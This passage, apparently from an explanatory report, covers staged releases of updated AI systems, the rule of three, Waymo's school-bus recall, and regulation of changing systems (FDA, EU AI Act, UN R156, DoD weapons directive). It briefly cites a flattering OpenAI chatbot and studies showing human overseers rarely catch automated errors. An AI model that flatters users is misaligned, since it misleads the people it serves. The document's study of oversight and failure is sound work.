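Operators also differ in what they have seen. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user's experience. One test used groups such as husbands and unmarried people in place of individual users. Choosing a method for each group improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 4% to 60%, although some of the methods made the trade-off worse for some groups. Personal versions might suit a diagnostic program on one doctor's computer, but they make little sense for a robotaxi whose requests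 go to whichever agent is free.

### The steps of a release

Developers can usually find new errors more cheaply before a release than after it. A careful release lets the new version do more on its own at each step.

| Step | What happens | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The new version answers recorded cases | Cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong | Situations missing from the records |
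| Simulation | The new version acts in an artificial world | Results of its own actions, including dangerous ones | Anything the simulator gets wrong or nobody thought to include |
| Silent running | The new version receives live data, but only the old one acts | Trouble with current conditions | Faults that both versions share |
| Limited release | The new version controls a few machines | How operators and bystanders respond to it | Rare failures |
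| Monitoring | Engineers track the whole fleet | Rare failures, once they have happened | Failures that nobody notices or reports |

Replay lets developers calculate compatibility directly, as long as they know the right answers. It works well for a program that reads an X-ray, because the X-ray stays the same whatever the program outputs. In driving, a recording stops being useful soon after the new version does something different. If the new version sets off while the old one waited, the recorded cyclist will ride on as if the car had not moved.

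A simulated cyclist can react only in ways that engineers have provided for. The Straits Times reported that Waymo recalled software in November 2026 after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. An engineer simulating an officer directing traffic could easily forget to include such an obstruction.

Silent running lets people concentrate on the cases where the two versions disagree. If every case has a yes-or-no answer, the versions in the example disagree on 220 of the 1,000 cases, made up of 60 new errors and 160 repaired ones. Reviewing those 220 cases reveals every new error but none of the 40 cases that both versions get wrong.

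The first three steps usually test the machine alone, so they cannot show how many of its errors an operator would catch. A company could find out by having experienced operators use the new version in a simulator before release. These operators should know the old version well, because newcomers have no habits from it that the update could disrupt.

If monitoring finds a serious fault, the quickest remedy may be a rollback, which restores the old version. But a rollback is also an update. In the example, the old version gets right only 740 of the 900 cases that the new one gets right, so the rollback's compatibility is 82%, lower than the original update's. Operators who have just stopped checking the 160 repaired cases have to start checking them again. A quick rollback avoids most of this problem because operators have had little time to change their habits.

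### The rule of three

Rare failures get through these steps mainly because it takes so many cases to find them. Suppose a version fails with probability p in each case, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, testers need enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

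p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system has handled n cases without failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. A hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%. To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 cases in all.

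Suppose a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take the whole fleet ten weeks. With a limited release to 5% of the cars, it would take 200 weeks, or nearly four years. The count starts again with each new version, unless engineers can show that the update does not affect how the cars behave near school buses.

Comparing two versions is just as hard. Suppose the old version fails on average once in 10,000 cases and the new one twice in 10,000. If testers try each version on 10,000 cases, there is about a 39% chance that the new one will look no worse than the old one.

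The rule also holds only if the test cases resemble the ones the system will meet later. Tests on thirty thousand buses on sunny suburban roads give little evidence of how the system will handle a bus on a dark, wet morning. Simulation can supply millions of cases, but they only show how often the system fails in the simulator.

### Waymo's August release and the school buses

Waymo's recall over school buses resulted from a release on 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted what other road users were about to do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to make room. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall report to NHTSA and said the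 feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release.

As with OpenAI's flattering chatbot, changes that each seemed reasonable did harm when combined. Replaying recordings of stopped school buses might have exposed the fault, because the old version would have waited where the new one started moving. The recall report does not explain why Waymo's tests missed the fault.

Waymo put the release on most of its cars in mid-September. On 22 September, its monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in the same month an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, which led NHTSA to open an investigation in October.

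A limited release could easily have missed the fault, which Waymo linked to 12 traffic citations over about seven weeks. If its cars met 3,000 stopped school buses a week, that is one citation for every 1,750 encounters. At that rate, a release to 5% of the cars for the four weeks before mid-September would have had a 29% chance of producing at least one citation. The chance of spotting the fault was probably higher, since the first known case showed up in Waymo's monitoring without a citation.

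In October, Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction without waiting for the next regular update. The correction gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over moving out of the way. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

The formal recall came in December and covered 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall changed nothing in the cars. Violations in December and January therefore cast doubt on the November correction.

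### The dispute with the Austin school district

Cameras on Austin's school buses record passing vehicles. On 20 November the district's lawyer wrote that five violations had happened since Waymo announced its fix in a letter of 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. Waymo's letter evidently led the district to expect the problem to be over.

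The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, it said its recent fixes were enough.

A company can restrict what its machines do while it works on a fault, without rolling back the whole version and losing its other improvements. Waymo has since done this for other faults. When its cars drove into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it developed a permanent fix, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving when cars entered closed construction zones. Keeping cars away from school buses would have limited service much more, because the hours the district named include the morning and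 evening rush. But school buses run on fixed routes, so Waymo could have offered to avoid particular streets at particular times.

In early December the district offered its buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and they worked together for four hours. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo described the purpose as "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it was reviewing what it had learned (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). That statement does not establish whether the recordings were used for training.

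Such recordings could help a car recognise flashing lights on an unfamiliar bus. They would do little to fix the fault in the August release, in which a car set off because its software classified it as blocking somebody. Seven parked buses also can't reproduce a busy road where human drivers are passing the bus illegally. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said two or three more violations followed the tests.

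### Violations after the correction

By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reported another on 25 March, which the NTSB added to its investigation. The violations may not all have the same cause.

- A car may still have had the August software. This is possible only until 17 November.
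- The correction may have been incomplete, so that a car still put clearing the way first in some situations.
- A car may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, a different fault from the one in the recall.
- A person may have given the car a wrong answer, as a remote agent did on 12 January.

On 12 January the car stopped, as the November correction intended, and then asked for help. Counting this violation as a failure of that correction would lead engineers to look for the fault in the wrong part of the system. Retraining the car to recognise a bus's flashing lights would remove the need to ask, while better training for agents would help only when a car asks.

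The August release may not explain all the earlier violations either. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine between May 2025 and late January 2026. Any before 20 August must have had another cause.

NHTSA's November 2026 review of the correction, called a recall query, covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and will also examine what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal. Most of the known incidents came after the correction, which is bad news for Waymo but doesn't prove that the correction had no effect, because the later period is much longer. For example, if 12 incidents had happened in the nine weeks before the correction was complete and 18 in the next 36 weeks of school, 60% would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate fell from 1.3 to 0.5. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates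 because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo's claim that it has had no citations since March is more encouraging. At 3,000 encounters a week, 20 weeks of school would bring 60,000 encounters, and by the rule of three the citation rate would be below 1 in 20,000, a large improvement on 1 in 1,750. However, the number of encounters is an assumption, the claim is Waymo's own, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

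The query was still open on 20 November 2026, and the NTSB had not published a final report. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026, so it could come as late as January 2028.

### What to tell operators about an update

Because Waymo owns all the cars in the recall, it did not have to send the notices that car owners normally receive. But remote agents, police officers and school bus drivers also form expectations about how a robotaxi behaves. Blad reports that Atlanta's school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop. The drivers had adjusted to a software fault, but they could not see which version a car was running.

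A useful notice to operators would begin with what the new version does worse, because operators who rely on their old habits will make mistakes there. A warehouse might write: "From Tuesday, arms 1 to 8 run version 12. It sometimes picks up two thin envelopes as one, which version 11 rarely did. Check every envelope pick for the first two weeks. Version 12 handles shiny bags better." A notice that mentions only the improved accuracy could make things worse by encouraging operators to check everything less carefully.

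The notice should also give the date on which each machine changes. In a staged release, an operator may watch both versions at once, so the screen should show which one each machine is running. Waymo's letter to the Austin district shows the danger of announcing a fix on the first day of a 12-day installation.

Operators probably learn to recognise a fault better by seeing it than by reading about it. Developers have examples of new errors from replay and silent running, and operators could practise on those before the update arrives. The recordings should include ordinary cases too, or operators will learn to expect an error in every one. Trainers can then check whether the notice worked by counting how many of the new errors each operator catches.

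Notices and practice sessions become impractical when updates arrive every few hours, as they can at Cursor. One alternative is to keep the old version running in the background after the release and alert the operator whenever the two versions disagree. In the example of 1,000 cases, this would produce 220 alerts, including all 60 new errors. About 27% of the alerts would therefore flag a real error, a much higher share than most of the failure monitors described earlier would achieve with a reliable machine. The alerts would miss the 40 failures that both versions share, but an experienced operator already checks the places where those occur.

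## How regulators approve and supervise systems that keep changing

Regulators have usually approved medical devices and cars as fixed designs. The manufacturer submits its test results, the regulator checks them, and the product stays much the same for years. If the developer keeps retraining the product, the results soon apply only to a version nobody uses. Cursor, for example, can release a new version of its coding agent every five hours. If each version needed a 90-day review, about 430 would be waiting when the regulator approved the first.

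Regulators can approve each important change to a system, approve a plan for changes in advance, or supervise how the developer manages changes. Many rules combine these approaches.

| What the regulator examines | Where it applies | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each important change | Medical software in the United States, unless a plan covers the change; some US autonomous weapons | Somebody outside the project examines the new version | Known faults stay in use during the review |
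| A plan for future changes | US medical devices with an approved plan; the EU's AI Act | Quick updates within agreed limits | Nobody outside the company has to check each result |
| The developer's process | UN rules on vehicle software | Covers any number of updates | A good process can still produce a bad update |

A slow review can also do harm. If the old version of a scanning program misses 20 more tumours a month than the new one, a three-month review leads to 60 more missed tumours. But the regulator has to examine the new version to know that it is better.

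Approving only the important changes has a similar problem, because somebody has to decide which changes are important before the review. An engineer can often judge a change to written instructions by reading the altered lines, but judging a change to a learned policy usually takes testing. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and someone reading that description would have no reason to expect the cars to start passing school buses.

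### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. Since 2022, federal law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications* explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

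A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and the reasons for them. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the software, and what results a new version must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

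Suppose a company sells a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the program every three months on images from more hospitals and to add a second brand of X-ray machine. The protocol might require each version to detect at least 92% of collapsed lungs in 2,000 images kept out of training. The impact assessment might list the risk that the second brand's brighter images hide small collapses, so the company would have to test those images separately. The company would need a new application if it later wanted the program to detect pneumonia, because the plan does not cover that use.

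An early device with such a plan was Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software shows medical staff how to move the probe when taking ultrasound images of the heart. In one of the studies behind the authorisation, eight nurses who were not ultrasound specialists used the software, and cardiologists judged their images. Testing a later version on stored images could not fully replace such a study, because different advice would lead a nurse to move the probe differently and produce different images.

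Plans are optional, and most AI devices on the American market have none. Many of these devices are older than the guidance. A manufacturer also has to know in advance what it will want to change, which is difficult before a device has been in use for long.

Even where manufacturers use these plans, an update can pass a protocol that tests only the machine and still leave its operators worse off. The more accurate version in the previous section would pass almost any test of accuracy, even though an experienced operator missed more errors when using it. A manufacturer could guard against this by adding a minimum level of compatibility to the protocol. According to Mondaq, the final guidance has a section on version control and covers updated labelling in more detail than the draft, which should at least help operators find out what has changed.

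Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a useless update will pass. Suppose each useless update has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the company tests 20 of them independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Small losses can also add up. If the protocol allows each version's detection rate to be one percentage point lower than the previous version's, a rate of 95% could fall to 85% after ten updates. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed, and replacing the test images from time to time, would reduce both risks.

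### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including software that helps to run power grids and road traffic, and AI in many medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Under article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, reject or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

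Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it and tell the provider if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The authority requirement addresses what happened at the ENEOS plant in Japan, where operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to stop the controller. A European company with such a system would have to settle beforehand whether its operators may stop it. The six-month minimum for logs is short, though, since the NTSB's investigation of Waymo's school-bus incidents has already taken longer.

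Article 15 addresses feedback loops by requiring the provider of a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. This wording fits a system that learns during operation better than one that its developer retrains periodically, although both can learn from records that their own actions have shaped. A regulator who looked only for biased outputs could also miss the fault in the earlier example of the hospital alert. The first prediction was correct, but retraining went wrong because the treatment worked and the records didn't show why patients had received it.

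Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act resembles the FDA's change control plans. A provider normally has to repeat its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the original assessment do not count as substantial. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a plan before authorising it, whereas providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

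These duties will apply later than the EU first intended. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. For AI built into regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption could last a long time if companies argue that retraining leaves the design unchanged.

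Critics object that such laws rely on people to do things they often do badly. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argues that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable because somebody is nominally checking it. The evidence on complacency and deskilling described earlier supports Green's first point. Warning operators about automation bias also does little to prevent it, since an operator can remember the warning and still approve the next request without reading it.

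The Act's defenders can argue that article 14 requires effective oversight, so a provider cannot comply just by putting a person in front of a screen. This is the better reading, but it will matter only if regulators ask for evidence. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. A company with a similar result would find it hard to claim that its approvals were effective, but it could avoid having such a result by never running the test. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

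### Software updates for cars

UN Regulation 156 applies in the European Union, Japan and other places that use the UN's system for approving vehicles. It mainly covers the manufacturer's process. An authority audits how the manufacturer manages software updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer checks whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. Otherwise, it can release the update itself. The manufacturer must also tell the vehicle's users about the update and make sure that a failed installation leaves the vehicle in a safe state.

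The regulation links the software in a vehicle to its approval through an identification number called an RxSWIN. An inspector can use the number to check whether a car is running approved software, but it does not show how well the car drives. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes amendments to the rules on these numbers. The amendments became binding on 4 June 2026 for every party applying the regulation, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026).

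Countries are also discussing whether to add provisions on software identification to the UN's other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) reports that at a meeting in February 2026, the manufacturers' association OICA doubted that this would add much and warned of circular references between the regulations. R156's main weakness with learned software is that the manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether an update matters, and neither the identification numbers nor the dispute about them affects this.

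In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and can sell them without government approval. NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall if it finds a safety defect. Many recalls now consist of a software update that the manufacturer sends over the internet, as Waymo's did. This is much faster than waiting for owners to visit a garage, but it happens only after the fault has reached the road, and NHTSA doesn't test the correction first.

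A Tesla recall in December 2023 shows how difficult it can be for an update to correct a problem that depends partly on how drivers behave. The recall covered about two million cars with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA was concerned that drivers were not paying enough attention, and Tesla's update added warnings and checks. In April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. NHTSA also noted that part of the remedy worked only if owners switched it on, and that drivers could easily reverse it.

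No comparable recall process covers the people who advise robotaxis remotely. Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA asking it to investigate remote assistance, after his inquiry found that companies set their own standards. He accepts that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that he was also working on legislation, though he had not yet announced a text.

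A legal limit on transmission delay would be easy to check but would leave out the time staff spend looking and thinking. A limit on the total time from request to answer would cover both, but it could push staff to answer before they had looked properly, so it would need to come with a check on how often the answers are right.

### Retesting autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets rules for weapons that can select targets. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons that an operator watches and can stop also count. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define that phrase.

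The directive requires further testing when a weapon changes after its first operational tests. Testers must confirm that the change has not weakened critical safety features and look for new operating states. Suppose a gun turret has four states: searching, tracking, waiting for confirmation and firing. An update that lets it go straight from tracking to firing changes the routes between those states, so the department's director of operational testing can order new tests of the whole system.

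Retraining can make a weapon more dangerous without changing the four states or the routes between them. For example, the turret's software could start to mistake buses for armoured vehicles. Under the directive, testers must also look for "other relevant changes", which would include this mistake, but the directive doesn't specify how much a learned system's behaviour may change before it needs more testing.

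Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A modified weapon needs new approval if, for example, its algorithms or intended targets have changed too much for the earlier approval to cover them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for limits on these waivers and for transparent reviews.

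Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crews against sudden attacks are exempt from the senior review if they engage objects such as incoming missiles. Patriot, the best-known example of crews failing to catch an automated weapon's errors, appears to fit this description in its automatic mode, so it would have to go through testing but not the senior review. The exemption is practical because missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to approve each shot, but that speed also makes it difficult for crews to supervise the weapon.

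The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in what a system can do, and to review that training periodically so that operators understand the system's limits. Before a weapon enters service, its developers must also demonstrate that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick correction and thorough retesting can conflict, especially in war, and the directive leaves officials to balance them.

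In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, followed by a review every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires agencies to prevent companies from materially modifying AI systems that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect crews from some unexpected updates if the officials who approve a change to a system also tell its operators. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says the order could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new directive.

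Other documents from 2026 favour speed. A memorandum of 28 September on defences against drones bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This avoids duplicate reviews when the system is the same. When software has been retrained, though, somebody may have to test the new version to find out whether the change is material.

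*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes revised targeting guidance in which AI is expected to start actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the guidance became practice, more soldiers would do the kind of monitoring that Patriot crews found so hard.

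### Responsibility when both the operator and the machine fail

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish suggests that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

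One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes. Elish also discusses the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions.

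A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows the strengths and limits of her argument. A test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. According to the NTSB, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

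There is also a good case for holding that operator answerable. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her job was to watch the road, she had the controls in front of her, and Uber prohibited phone use. Looking at a phone is a choice, unlike the gradual loss of attention that affects even motivated people. If trained operators never had to answer for such choices, employers and pedestrians could not rely on them.

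Both arguments can be right about the same accident. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. The operator's fault does not reduce the company's, because a company that knows operators become complacent and still relies on one person to catch every error has chosen to accept that risk.

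Safety investigators often ask whether other people with the same training would have acted the same way in the same situation. If one of the Anthropic testers who didn't refuse the dangerous command had caused real damage, punishing that person would have done little to prevent the next case, because most of the others would have made the same mistake. Blaming an operator would be much more reasonable if 95% of operators would have noticed the danger. But investigators who use this test can excuse too much when a whole workforce has fallen into a bad habit that each member could have avoided.

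In the Austin school-bus case, the remote agent gave the wrong answer, but Waymo set the conditions the agent worked under. It decided how to train its agents, measured how quickly they worked and designed a car that would act on a single answer. The agent's share of the blame depends on facts that investigators have not yet published, such as how clearly the agent could see the bus.

Updates make it even harder to assign blame. Suppose a crew chief misses the new fault with thin envelopes described earlier. The company is mostly to blame if it gave no warning, but the crew chief bears more of the blame if they had read a clear notice and practised on examples. Retraining on one operator's wrong label may also introduce a fault that appears months later, when an operator who had nothing to do with the label is using the machine.

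Harsh punishment can leave wrong answers in the training data, because an operator who expects to lose their job over one has a reason not to report it. Companies can reduce this risk by treating honest mistakes differently from recklessness and from attempts to hide an error.

Some new laws place more responsibility on companies. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, a person in the driving seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself. That person must still respond to a proper request from the car to take over, so the law will depend on these requests coming early enough for people to act.

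The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can hold a manufacturer liable for defects that arise from updates or continued learning under the manufacturer's control. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A pedestrian hit by a defective car could therefore claim the full amount from the manufacturer, even if a remote operator's wrong answer to the car also contributed to the crash.
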